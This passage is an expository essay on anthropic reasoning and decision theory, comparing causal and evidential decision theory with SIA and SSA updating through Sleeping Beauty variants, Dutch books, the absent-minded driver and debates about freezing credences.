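CDT needs to update by the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule that favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain with one's evidence. In the calculator bet, X and its negation each start with a credence of 0.5. The display would read "true" for 0.99N copies if X is true and for 0.01N if it is false. SIA multiplies each credence by the number of copies and rescales, which gives a credence of 0.99 in X, so the agent breaks even at $99. In bets of this kind, SIA includes the expected number of bettors in the credences and CDT leaves it out of the payoffs, so the break-even odds are the same as from the prior.

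Jessica Taylor proved a more general result in 2016. It applies to environments in which an agent passes through a series of states, sees an observation in each, and acts without remembering earlier steps. A policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. Taylor showed that if a policy is optimal ex ante, a CDT agent with SIA credences has no reason to deviate from it. Whatever the agent observes, every action the policy allows has at least as high an expected value as any other, given the agent's SIA credences about which state it is in and assuming that it follows the policy at every other step.

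To see why, suppose that on seeing o a policy sometimes takes action a, although action b has a higher expected value by the SIA credences. Shifting a small amount of probability from a to b changes the policy's ex ante value, to a first approximation, by the gain from b in each state that shows o, weighted by the expected number of visits to that state. SIA credences are these expected numbers of visits, rescaled to add up to 1. The shift therefore raises the ex ante value too, so the original policy cannot have been optimal.

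For example, the absent-minded driver cannot tell his two intersections apart. Suppose he receives nothing for turning off at the first, $4 for turning off at the second and $1 for driving past both. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his ex ante value is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. With that policy he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so SIA gives him a credence of 3/5 in being at the first and 2/5 in being at the second. Turning off is worth 2/5 × $4 = $1.60. He can expect $2 if he continues from the first intersection and $1 if he continues from the second, so continuing is worth 3/5 × $2 + 2/5 × $1 = $1.60. Both actions have the same value, so he has no reason to abandon the policy.

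A policy can pass Taylor's test without being optimal. Wei Dai gave a version of the driver's problem that pays $1 for turning off at the first intersection, $0 for turning off at the second and $2 for continuing through both. The driver should continue at both. But suppose his policy is always to turn off. He then knows he is at the first intersection, and he expects to turn off at the second and get nothing if he continues. A CDT agent therefore keeps turning off and gets only $1. Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the test, although its ex ante value, about 88 cents, is the lowest of any policy. Taylor had compared policies that pass to Nash equilibria among players who share a goal, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Dai found CDT's verdict crazy. An EDT driver avoids it because he expects to do the same thing at both intersections.

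*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) attributes the result that CDT can rationalise optimal policies to Piccione and Rubinstein, and examines how far it extends to problems with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, unlike the case of the two transparent boxes, the agent cannot see into the box that may hold $1 million. CDT ordinarily recommends taking both boxes. But if the agent has a credence of 0.5 that it is a simulation run by the predictor, taking one box may cause the predictor to fill the real box. CDT then favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

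The agent must also have the right credence in being a simulation. Suppose the predictor is 75 per cent accurate because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. SIA gives the agent a credence of 1/3 in being simulated, since there is one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails. An agent that leaves the coin at 1/2 and divides the tails half between the two copies has a credence of 1/4. With either credence, the agent takes one box at the usual stakes. But if the visible sum is $400,000, taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $650,000. The SIA agent compares a third of $1 million with two-thirds of $400,000 and takes one box, while the other agent compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes both.

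Some predictors don't work by running copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues let some part of the world depend on the agent's policy through any function, and show that a model with simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly if the function is a polynomial of a certain kind. For any differentiable function, they construct credences that make the ex ante optimal policy one that a CDT agent could accept. The agent may also accept worse policies. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, CDT accepts cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy ex ante, and also with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst. In some cases where the function has a sudden jump, no reasonable theory about which copy one might be will make CDT accept the ex ante optimal policy.

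### Matching credences to a decision theory

Philosophers reached the same trade-off through the Sleeping Beauty problem. In it, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3, as SIA implies.

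Briggs argues that the answer depends on which decision theory is right. Suppose Beauty is offered a bet at every waking that wins her $1 if the coin landed tails and loses her L dollars if it landed heads. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × L, so she should break even at L = $2.

| Beauty's approach | Credence in tails | Dollars she counts if tails | Break-even loss |
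|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | 1/2 | 1 | $1 |
| CDT, thirder | 2/3 | 1 | $2 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |
| EDT, thirder | 2/3 | 2 | $4 |

The extra waking should affect the odds once. A thirder who follows CDT counts it in her credence. A halfer who follows EDT counts it in her winnings, because she expects to accept the bet on both days or neither. A thirder who follows EDT counts it in both, just as the updating agent counts its calculator's evidence twice, and a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all.

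A bookmaker can exploit either mistake. Briggs cites Christopher Hitchcock's argument against the CDT halfer. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, with a few cents added to each bet to make it attractive. On heads she loses $15 and wins back $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses about $5 either way. An EDT halfer would refuse the second bet because she would expect to lose $20 on tails, not $10.

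Briggs adds a Dutch book against the EDT thirder. The Sunday bet now wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Since the EDT thirder expects to win the $5 twice if the coin lands tails, she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10, which is zero before the few added cents. With those cents she accepts, and she again loses about $5 however the coin lands.

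According to Briggs's proof, the other two combinations are safe if Beauty makes the same choice whenever her evidence is the same, accepting a bet gives her no evidence about whether she will win it, and the bet brings her only the stated winnings or losses. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) supports one of these combinations. In additive decision problems, which include typical Dutch books, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected total winnings, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. Outside this class, a CDT agent with imperfect memory can have trouble coordinating with her past and future choices, whatever her credences, as Dai's driver does.

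*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) claims that even CDT thirders can be exploited in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. This is consistent with Briggs's proof if the generalised version violates one of the proof's conditions. Together with Briggs's argument against EDT thirders, Korzukhin's result gives everyone a reason to be a halfer. But if Hitchcock's argument against CDT halfers also holds, a CDT agent would lose with either credence, which counts against CDT itself. Korzukhin thinks CDT thirders can be exploited because CDT lets the value of outcomes that the agent knows are impossible affect her choice. For instance, Beauty may be certain that she will choose the same way on both days, and still consider what she would gain by accepting a bet today if she refused it tomorrow. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) restates the pairing and also concludes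 that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

CDT also has problems in other cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a sequence of choices in which the loss is certain. Someone who prefers EDT for other reasons is unlikely to abandon it over the calculator bet when a halfer's credences would also correct the odds.

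### Ruling out only the worlds without one's evidence

The halfer's updating rule is one of a family based on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which an agent treats itself as a random member of a chosen class of observers, the reference class. The smallest class the agent can choose contains only the observers who have exactly its evidence. Every member of that class has that evidence, so having it does not favour one world over another as long as each contains at least one such observer. The agent rules out the worlds that contain none and rescales its credences in the rest.

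Briggs describes essentially the same operation by dividing what the agent learns into two parts. The first, "Somebody in the universe reads 'true'", is about what the world is like, and the agent conditions on it. The second, "I am one of those who read 'true'", is about the agent's place in the world, and under the Halfer Rule it doesn't change the agent's credences about what the world is like.

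For a lone agent with one calculator, the two claims are equivalent, and its credence in X rises to 0.99 as usual. If there are N copies whose calculators err independently, the chance that at least one display reads "true" is 1 − 0.01^N if X is true and 1 − 0.99^N if X is false. Both chances approach 1 as N grows, so the first claim becomes uninformative.

| Number of copies | Credence in X after "true" | Expected bettors if X is true | Expected bettors if X is false | Break-even loss under EDT |
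|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | $99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.01 | $99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.9 | 1.05 | $99 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 99 | 1.58 | $99 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 990 | 10 | $99 |

With a thousand copies, the agent has in effect stopped updating on the display, although it never decided to freeze its credences. The number of winners makes up for what the agent no longer learns about X from the display, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 throughout.

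A commenter on Christiano's post proposed this combination of EDT and minimal-reference-class SSA, and another doubted that it would leave credences unchanged in a large universe. The objection is that if observations are random, one can describe the possible worlds more finely, and an agent whose calculator shows "no" can then rule out the worlds in which it shows "yes". But each world here is a description of a whole universe, and a universe with many of both displays remains possible whichever one the agent sees. The agent could rule out worlds this way if each description also specified which of the many copies it was.

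In a reply to Taylor's result, Caspar Oesterheld explained why the odds are correct. SSA divides the credence in each world equally among the observers in it who have the agent's evidence. EDT then evaluates the agent's action as if all of them took it. When the agent adds up the value over every position it might occupy, the division by the number of observers cancels, leaving the ex ante value of responding to that evidence with that action. In the driver's problem, for example, the credence in each longer route is split in half between the two intersections, and adding up the value over both intersections gives 4p(1 − p) + p² again.

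The weak update can still matter in small worlds, as with the two transparent boxes. An agent sees $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other. If the predictor reached its forecast without creating anyone who saw a full box, nobody in the worlds with an empty box has the agent's evidence, so the agent rules those worlds out and takes both boxes. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent and showed it a full box, somebody has the evidence whether or not the real box is full. The agent then can't rule out the worlds with an empty box, and it takes only the million, like an agent with frozen credences.

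Christiano replied that the difference between these cases depends on a doubtful idea of nonexistence. He could not see in what sense an agent is absent from a world that contains something perfectly matching its choice. He suggested that an agent should exclude only the worlds in which its present decision has no effects. Dai noted in his founding post that excluding such worlds and rescaling the rest never affects the choice. The update then describes something that already happens in an expected-utility calculation. The commenter who had proposed the update accepted this and agreed that leaving it out was simpler. Dai had already called the same update useless busywork at best in his comments on Oesterheld's reply.

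An agent that retains the step must accept some odd credences. Briggs complains that irrelevant detail can dramatically change the Halfer Rule's results, whereas the thirders' rule is stable. In the table above, the agent's credence in X falls from 0.99 to 0.50 as the number of copies it will never meet grows. This doesn't harm an impartial EDT agent, which compensates for the lower credence when it adds up everyone's winnings. An agent that follows CDT, or that cares only about its own money, has no such total to compensate with. With a thousand copies, a credence of 0.50 would make it risk a loss of at most about $1, the same as if it had not consulted the calculator.

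Dai's larger worry was that the step could prevent agents with different observations from coordinating. He ranks CDT with SIA lowest because it cannot guarantee that even agents with the same observation will make the best joint choice. EDT with minimal-reference-class SSA can guarantee this, but it fails when agents have different observations, where updateless decision theory can still succeed. Being a halfer may not protect an EDT agent in those cases, since Conitzer gives a Dutch book that works against both halfers and thirders.

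## Whether predictable losses show that updating is a mistake

An EDT agent that rules out only the worlds where nobody has its evidence gets the calculator bet right. It can still lose money for certain if it expects its choice to match choices it makes on different evidence. Conitzer showed this with a variant of Sleeping Beauty with rooms of different colours.

### Bets in a white room and a black room

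Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, by which time she has forgotten Monday. The only new information she gets on waking is the colour of her room. Two fair coins determine the colours. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's, meaning black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black.

On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the second coin lands "opposite". He offers nothing in the grey room. The Sunday ticket therefore gains $22 or loses $20, and each room ticket gains $9 or loses $24.

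| Monday's and Tuesday's rooms | Prior credence | Sunday ticket | Room tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white, grey | 1/4 | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| white, black | 1/4 | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| black, white | 1/4 | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| black, grey | 1/4 | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

If Beauty buys every ticket, she loses $2 however the coins land. On Sunday the first ticket is worth 0.5 × $22 − 0.5 × $20 = $1 to her, so she buys it under either EDT or CDT.

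Suppose she then wakes in a white room. She rules out the last row of the table and gives each of the others a credence of 1/3, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because every row contains two wakings and each of the three remaining rows contains exactly one in a white room. If Beauty follows EDT, she notices that a black room would present her with the same problem with the colours swapped. She concludes that if she buys here, she also buys there. The room ticket is then worth

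2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

and she buys it. She reasons the same way in a black room, and the bookmaker collects his $2.

A CDT agent counts only the ticket in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses it. An agent with frozen credences values the policy of buying room tickets at 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3, so she also refuses. Both keep the Sunday ticket, which has an expected gain of $1.

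The updating EDT agent makes the same kind of error here as in the calculator bet. A room ticket risks about $2.67 per dollar of possible gain. Judged from the prior, Beauty breaks even at a risk of $2 per dollar, because "opposite" gives her two chances to buy and "grey" gives her one. Seeing a white room also doubles her credence in "opposite" relative to "grey", which raises her limit to $4. Conitzer describes the error as a selection bias. The white room rules out the world where buying in a black room would have lost money, so she judges her black-room purchases by a sample that leaves out the losing one.

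Briggs proved that an EDT halfer is safe from Dutch books, but the proof covers only cases where Beauty always wakes with the same information. Conitzer points out that it could be extended if her winnings from awakenings with other evidence were the same whether she bought or refused the current bet, since they would then cancel out. In the coloured rooms, those winnings depend on her choice, so the proof can't be extended this way. This matters for defences of the halfer position such as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, which relies on EDT to protect a halfer from Hitchcock's earlier Dutch book.

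### Whether the choices really match

The argument works only if a choice is evidence about choices made with different but symmetric information. Beauty could instead treat her choice in a white room as evidence only about her choices in white rooms. She would then value the room ticket at −$2 and avoid the predictable loss.

Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in her right ear. One could add details that remove the link between Beauty's decisions, such as a scan showing that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But one could equally add that the scan shows the colour has no influence on how she decides. The Dutch book is a problem for EDT if it succeeds under at least one such description.

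The link also does not have to be perfect. Let d be how much buying, rather than refusing, raises her credence that she buys in the other coloured room if she wakes there. The ticket is then worth 2/3 × $9 × (1 + d) − 1/3 × $24, or 6d − 2 dollars, which is positive when d is above 1/3.

A Dutch book is weak evidence against a way of updating if the bookmaker knows more than his customer. Suppose a thirder pays $15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and $20 on Monday for one that pays $30 on tails. She loses $5 either way, but only if somebody makes sure that she doesn't get the second offer again on Tuesday. If she knew about this arrangement, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and refuse. Conitzer's bookmaker, by contrast, needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can see. She would still buy his bets even if he took the same drug as she does and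 explained his whole strategy to her beforehand.

Loss of memory isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one who wakes only in white rooms and one who wakes only in black rooms. They can't communicate, and they bet from a joint account whose balance both want to maximise. Each twin makes the calculation above, and the account always loses $2. The twins have exactly the same goal, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can be rational and still bring about a bad result together.

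Conitzer blames EDT for the loss, since he thinks nobody would dispute the credences of 1/3. A commenter on Christiano's post concluded from the example that EDT should not be combined with any updating on observations. The loss doesn't show which conclusion is right, because giving up either EDT or the update prevents it. A halfer could also avoid the loss by adopting a reference class that includes the white and black wakings and excludes the grey ones. Her credence in "opposite" would then stay at 1/2, and she would refuse the room ticket. Conitzer replies that this class is hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and that credences shouldn't depend on which bets are on offer.

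### A lottery ticket and a thousand copies

Another comment on Christiano's post describes a plan that looks bad even though no bookmaker is involved. An agent cares only about how much money a particular charity receives. It can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 for the charity. It can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of knowledge it likes.

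The commenter's plan, "buy and copy", is to buy the ticket and, if it wins, make 1,000 copies with the same observations that the agent has when it adopts the plan. If the ticket loses, the agent makes no copies. Given the plan, there are 1,001 observers with the agent's evidence if the ticket wins and one if it loses. By SIA, its credence in winning is

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

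An EDT agent that updates by SIA therefore values the plan at $91 and prefers it to donating $10. Ex ante, the plan is worth 1 per cent of $100, or $1. The copies give nothing to the charity and don't affect the draw. Even 11 copies would make the plan seem better than donating.

If a thousand such agents followed the plan, about ten would win, and their charities would receive $1,000 in total. The winners' worlds would then contain 10,010 observers with the relevant evidence, and the other worlds would contain 990. So 91 per cent of these observers would be right to think that their ticket had won, even though the charities would have received $10,000 if every agent had donated instead. The credence matches the proportion of observers whose ticket won, but the charity's money doesn't grow with the number of observers. As with Yudkowsky's paperclips, updating counts the evidence once when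 it should not influence the decision at all.

This plan is a problem for SIA in particular. An agent that rules out only the worlds where no one has its evidence keeps its credence in winning at 1 per cent, because someone has that evidence whether the ticket wins or loses. The coloured rooms are therefore a more general objection to updating than the lottery.

### Whether a loss from Sunday's standpoint matters

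DiGiovanni accepts the arithmetic of the Dutch books but denies that it reveals a mistake. He discusses the bets Briggs devised against an EDT thirder, but his defence applies equally to the coloured rooms. The defence depends on whether Beauty can commit to a plan on Sunday. If she can, she compares plans before she has anything to update on, sees that buying every ticket loses $2, and commits to buying only the Sunday ticket. This gives her an expected gain of $1, and the bookmaker can't exploit her.

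If she can't bind herself, she later finds herself in a white room, deciding whether to buy one ticket, and can no longer change whether she bought the Sunday ticket. Given her current credences and the link between her choices, buying is worth $4. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse merely because someone looking at the whole sequence from Sunday would have wanted her to. He compares her to a person who meets Omega without having had a chance to commit. Promising to pay would have been sensible before the toss, but someone "born into" the problem has no reason to pay.

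DiGiovanni rejects the objection that if Beauty commits to acting as though she had not updated, she doesn't really use her updated credences and shouldn't hold them. The reply is that EDT tells an agent to take the best available action. A commitment makes some actions unavailable, but the agent still uses its credences in every decision that remains.

An opponent could also insist, as a basic principle, that choices should be optimal according to the prior. DiGiovanni says he can't show that such a person is wrong, but he objects that the Dutch book was supposed to persuade people who did not already accept the principle. This objection seems right. The table of outcomes proves that Beauty's choices don't fit together as a plan, but her choice in the white room is irrational only if we also assume that it should fit into the best plan as judged on Sunday.

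DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, grants that it might be reasonable to decide ahead of time to be updateless. He objects to appealing to sure losses when no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one. If Beauty had come into existence in the white room with a full understanding of the game, nobody would ever have occupied the earlier perspective from which the table of outcomes is calculated.

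The lottery is harder for DiGiovanni to deal with, because commitment doesn't help. When the agent commits to the plan, it already has the evidence that the copies will share, so it already values the plan at $91. Committing earlier wouldn't help either if the agent could choose to give the copies its earlier state of knowledge instead. In a footnote on this type of case, DiGiovanni concedes that "managing the anthropic news", or arranging for more observers to have one's evidence if things go well, is counterintuitive, but says it resembles other awkward results that he already accepts as a supporter of EDT.

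One of these is XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has struck your property or you will pay, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because refusing would mean that the disaster had happened. DiGiovanni defends paying by arguing that, once the letter has arrived, it is logically impossible to refuse and find no disaster. He adds that an EDT agent could have committed in advance not to pay. But this kind of advance commitment seems unavailable in the lottery, so his comparison makes the plan look less troubling than it is.

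### People who exist for a moment

DiGiovanni found a precedent for his defence in the work of the philosopher Brian Hedden. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book, separates the view into two claims: that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

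Hedden motivates the view with puzzle cases about personal identity and the thought that what is rational for someone depends on their state of mind at the time. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) also attacks the use of diachronic Dutch books, whose bets come at different times. He argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, and uses this idea to rebut arguments that draw conclusions about rational belief from how an agent behaves over time.

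He objects that such arguments beg the question. Everyone agrees that several people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without any of them being irrational. Anyone who denies that this can happen with several time-slices of one person is assuming that those time-slices are answerable for one another, which is the claim in dispute. On this view, Beauty on Sunday and Beauty in the white room are like two customers who each place a sensible bet with the same bookmaker.

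Hedden's thesis conflicts, as he says, with conditionalisation as a rule about how your current credences should fit with your old ones. DiGiovanni therefore can't rely on the thesis for support and also say that Beauty must arrive at 2/3 by revising what she believed on Sunday. He would have to say that her present evidence supports a credence of 2/3, whatever she believed before. He can say this, since he thinks beliefs should follow principles about evidence.

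Conitzer's twins are a harder case for the view. They are two people, as Hedden's comparison requires, but they share an account and a goal, and they lose money every time. We would probably tell two business partners who lost money this way to change their method, even if we didn't call either of them irrational. Hedden can agree that the method is bad for the pair and still deny that either twin has made a mistake, but that doesn't show that an agent choosing a decision procedure should ignore the loss.

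Dutch books spread over time are also suspect because they can be used to support the Reflection Principle, which requires your current credence to match the credence you expect to have later. A person who expects to be drunk tonight and overconfident about driving home is right to violate Reflection, even though a bookmaker could profit from the mismatch. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* starts from such counterexamples and asks whether we should reject all such arguments, including the standard one for conditionalisation. Briggs had proposed a test to distinguish Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. The article argues that her test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

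Beauty's case doesn't obviously involve self-doubt. On Sunday she doesn't expect to reason badly in the white room, and she already agrees that 2/3 will be the right credence there. She disagrees with her later self about whether to buy the bet. So the reason for dismissing bets that exploit a sensible person who expects to be drunk may not apply to Conitzer's bets.

DiGiovanni's defense of his exploited agents can also be applied to others. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, discusses a game in which CDT agents lose $5 while EDT agents gain $5 on average. The post attributes the CDT agents' losses to their being paired with other CDT agents. With the same partner, a CDT agent who had acted differently would have faced an expected loss of $15. The post concludes that this kind of exploitation doesn't undermine the agent's rationality. Anyone who accepts that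 each choice need only be best given everything else should presumably defend CDT halfers, whom Hitchcock's bets exploit, in the same way. The losses would then not help us choose among the combinations of decision theory and update rule.

### Fitting beliefs to a decision theory

DiGiovanni has a separate objection to the idea that EDT agents should be halfers and CDT agents thirders. Most people who think about these theories are unsure which is correct. If their credences had to compensate for their decision theory, someone becoming more sympathetic to CDT would have to move their credence in tails from 1/2 towards 2/3 without learning anything about the coin. He calls this "bizarrely ad hoc" and can't think of another subject where beliefs about the world should depend on one's uncertainty about how to act.

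He also thinks Christiano is inconsistent. Christiano allows principles such as simplicity to help choose an agent's prior, but allows no similar principle to recommend an update rule. DiGiovanni offers an argument for updating that doesn't mention bets. Take a world w, described without saying which of its observers you are. Suppose that if you exist in w, you are equally likely to be any of its observers. Then

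P(I observe o | w) = P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who observe o) / (all observers in w).

If you were certain to exist in any world with observers, the first factor is 1, and the result is SSA with all observers as the reference class. If your chance of existing was instead proportional to the total number of observers, the first factor is too, so that number cancels and the result is SIA.

The formula assumes that you might have been any of the observers. On another view, you could only ever have been the person you are, so there was no random selection among observers for you to learn from. DiGiovanni admits that this view has some merit, and a critic in the comments complained that he simply picks the assumption he needs. He finds the assumption plausible because "I" may refer to a first-person perspective that could have belonged to any observer, but this is not a proof. His argument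 therefore shows that updating is defensible, but not that it is required.

The same critic compared combining SIA with EDT to making purple paint. You can add the red before the blue or after it, but if you follow both recipes, you add red twice and get the wrong colour. Similarly, the critic argued, you can account for Beauty's extra waking through her credences or through the value of her bet, but doing both counts it twice. DiGiovanni replied that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they are not two recipes for the same thing. The paint comparison explains how to get the ex ante odds, but he had never accepted that he should want them.

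He develops this attitude into a method in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026). Someone might play a dice game because it feels right, then assign higher probabilities to the outcomes where they win to justify playing. DiGiovanni thinks people do something similar when they start from a strong intuition about a case and pick whatever beliefs or decision rule will support it. Such intuitions can help us find reasons, but the reasons must be convincing in their own right.

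This criticism works fairly well against someone who finds 99 to 1 obviously correct in the calculator bet but can't say why. It is less effective against Conitzer, whose table identifies a fault in the purchases, namely that together they lose in every outcome. By DiGiovanni's own method, that is a candidate reason, so he has to argue that it carries no weight for Beauty in the white room, which brings him back to his claim about standpoints.

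### Red jackets

DiGiovanni also argues that his opponents don't meet their own standard, because an EDT agent that avoids anthropic updating can still do badly ex ante. This happens in the coloured rooms to an agent that makes only the weak update. The proof that EDT without anthropic updating is optimal ex ante requires that the agents in your exact situation be the same ones whose choices match yours, and that you care about their winnings as much as your own. The coloured rooms violate the first condition because choices match across different situations. DiGiovanni constructs another case that violates it because people in the same situation may choose differently.

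Ten people close their eyes and enter a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. God offers everyone in a red jacket a bet that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The people in jackets, including you, can't see one another and all think through the problem in the same way.

Suppose you don't update on the jacket, because somebody was going to get one whichever way the coin fell. Your credence in heads is still 1/2. If you also think that the others might decide differently from you for reasons none of you is aware of, or if you care only about your own money, you may leave their losses out. The bet then looks worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and you accept. Before the coin was tossed, however, you had only a one in ten chance of getting a jacket on heads, so the policy of accepting was worth

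0.5 × 0.1 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.40.

The policy is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $10. An agent that updates by SIA gives heads a credence of 1/11 after seeing the jacket and, counting only its own money, also breaks even at a prize of $10. This agent counts the others once, through the update instead of the correlation. With a partial correlation, an agent that doesn't update breaks even at a prize between those for no correlation and full correlation. For example, if it cares about everyone's money, and its accepting raises its credence that each of the others accepts by one half, it breaks even at $5.50.

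The example shows that an agent can leave its credence alone and still do badly ex ante. But an agent that evaluates its whole policy with frozen credences avoids this problem. It includes the nine in ten chance of having no jacket if the coin lands heads, calculates an expected value of −$0.40, as anyone judging from before the toss would, and refuses. It also refuses the room tickets in Conitzer's case. DiGiovanni sets such agents aside at the start of his post, noting that their choices don't depend on any anthropic update rule. His counterexamples therefore count against people who hope to get ex ante results from a modest rule of belief, but not against those who accept the ex ante standard directly.

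### Which moment's credences to freeze

Some agents have reason to judge their choices from the ex ante standpoint. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of games whose players forget, recommends that AI agents and teams evaluate a move by its effect on the value of the game as judged before the start, rather than from the player's current situation onwards. It argues that such an agent should care about its effect on the overall result even if it controls only one decision at a time. Ex ante evaluation also avoids a technical problem. A player that judges from its current situation needs credences about where it is even in situations that its strategy never reaches, where it would have to condition on something impossible.

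Companies can compare policies before sending out ten agents, and programmers can do the same before writing one that will run in many places, so DiGiovanni's point about standpoints that nobody occupies doesn't apply to them. It applies better to people, who didn't choose their own decision procedures before they were born.

Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. An agent often expects its later self to act against its current preferences, because the later self will have updated or will care about its own interests. The agent may not want to fix a specific policy now, since its later self will be better informed or have more computing power. The natural solution is to make itself updateless and stop giving special weight to its own interests. If agents generally do this, most decisions will be made by agents that have stopped updating or were built never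 to update. Dai found it strange that updating would be philosophically correct if almost nobody ends up doing it.

DiGiovanni agreed that an agent should bind itself when it can, but only to the credences it has at the time. It can stop updating from then on and keep everything it has already learned. The other agents don't update because their predecessors bound them. He has no such predecessor, so their number doesn't show what he should do.

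That answer seems sufficient against the argument from numbers. Agents that bound themselves to serve their earlier preferences are not evidence against updating. Dai's observation does show that updating is unstable, in that an agent that updates will often want to stop. But DiGiovanni can grant this, because the reason to stop always concerns evidence the agent hasn't received yet.

The choice of moment has a large effect on the agent's odds. Suppose that in the calculator bet every copy consults a second calculator that also errs once in a hundred uses, independently of the first, and only copies that read "true" both times can bet. There are 9,801 times as many of these copies if X is true as if it is false.

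| When the EDT agent freezes its credences | Break-even loss after two "true" displays |
|---|---|
| before the first display | $9,801 |
| between the two displays | $970,299 |
| never | $96,059,601 |

An agent that freezes its credences between the displays avoids double-counting the second one but never stops double-counting the first. By DiGiovanni's standards this is not an error, because the agent already had a credence of 0.99 when it made the commitment and was never asked to choose a policy before that. He also points out that this kind of evidence is ordinary, since any feature that is more common among agents like you under one hypothesis than under another can serve as evidence in the same way. An adult who froze their credences today would therefore keep many old updates.

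Dai doubted that today is a privileged moment for fixing your credences. Suppose you're reluctant to become updateless now because you haven't yet solved the philosophical problems. You resolve that if you ever decide being updateless is correct, you will adopt today's credences rather than the ones you have then. When the time comes, you might reflect that your 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the idea, and that only a historical accident prevented him. Nothing seems to stop you from acting as if he had made it, and the same reasoning could take you back further.

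DiGiovanni replied that there is no accident to correct. The teenager might have preferred a different plan, but that isn't a mistake from the perspective of the person now deciding. He also doubted that returning to old credences would preserve the benefits of cooperating with agents who were once in a similar position, since your choice may no longer be closely correlated with theirs. Besides giving the teenager example, Dai had argued that people can't settle the matter by asking what their decision theory recommends, because human minds run on ideas, not a decision theory with a well-defined algorithm and utility function. DiGiovanni agreed completely and saw no conflict with his own view.

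Another commenter questioned whether any moment should have this authority. Your later self will know more than you do and will probably see the change as discovering who it really was, and few people would want their ten-year-old self to have fixed their outlook for good. This worry is partly misplaced, because an agent with frozen credences can still respond to everything it observes. But a ten-year-old's credences would also reflect mistakes in reasoning and omit ideas the child had not yet had, and a policy computed from them could keep those defects no matter how much evidence came in later.

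## Updating on arguments but not on observations

A reader of Christiano's post asked whether, if an EDT agent shouldn't update on observations, its credences can still change when it learns more mathematics or thinks of a new hypothesis. Lukas Finnveden, the commenter who had taken the coloured rooms to rule out all updating on observations, added that he wasn't sure about logical updates, which are changes of credence produced by reasoning or computation without a new observation of the world.

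One compromise is to freeze the agent's beliefs about which universe it inhabits and let proofs and calculations change its other beliefs. The agent would then keep the protection against double-counting that Christiano wanted, but could still correct its early mistakes in arithmetic.

### What stays fixed and what may change

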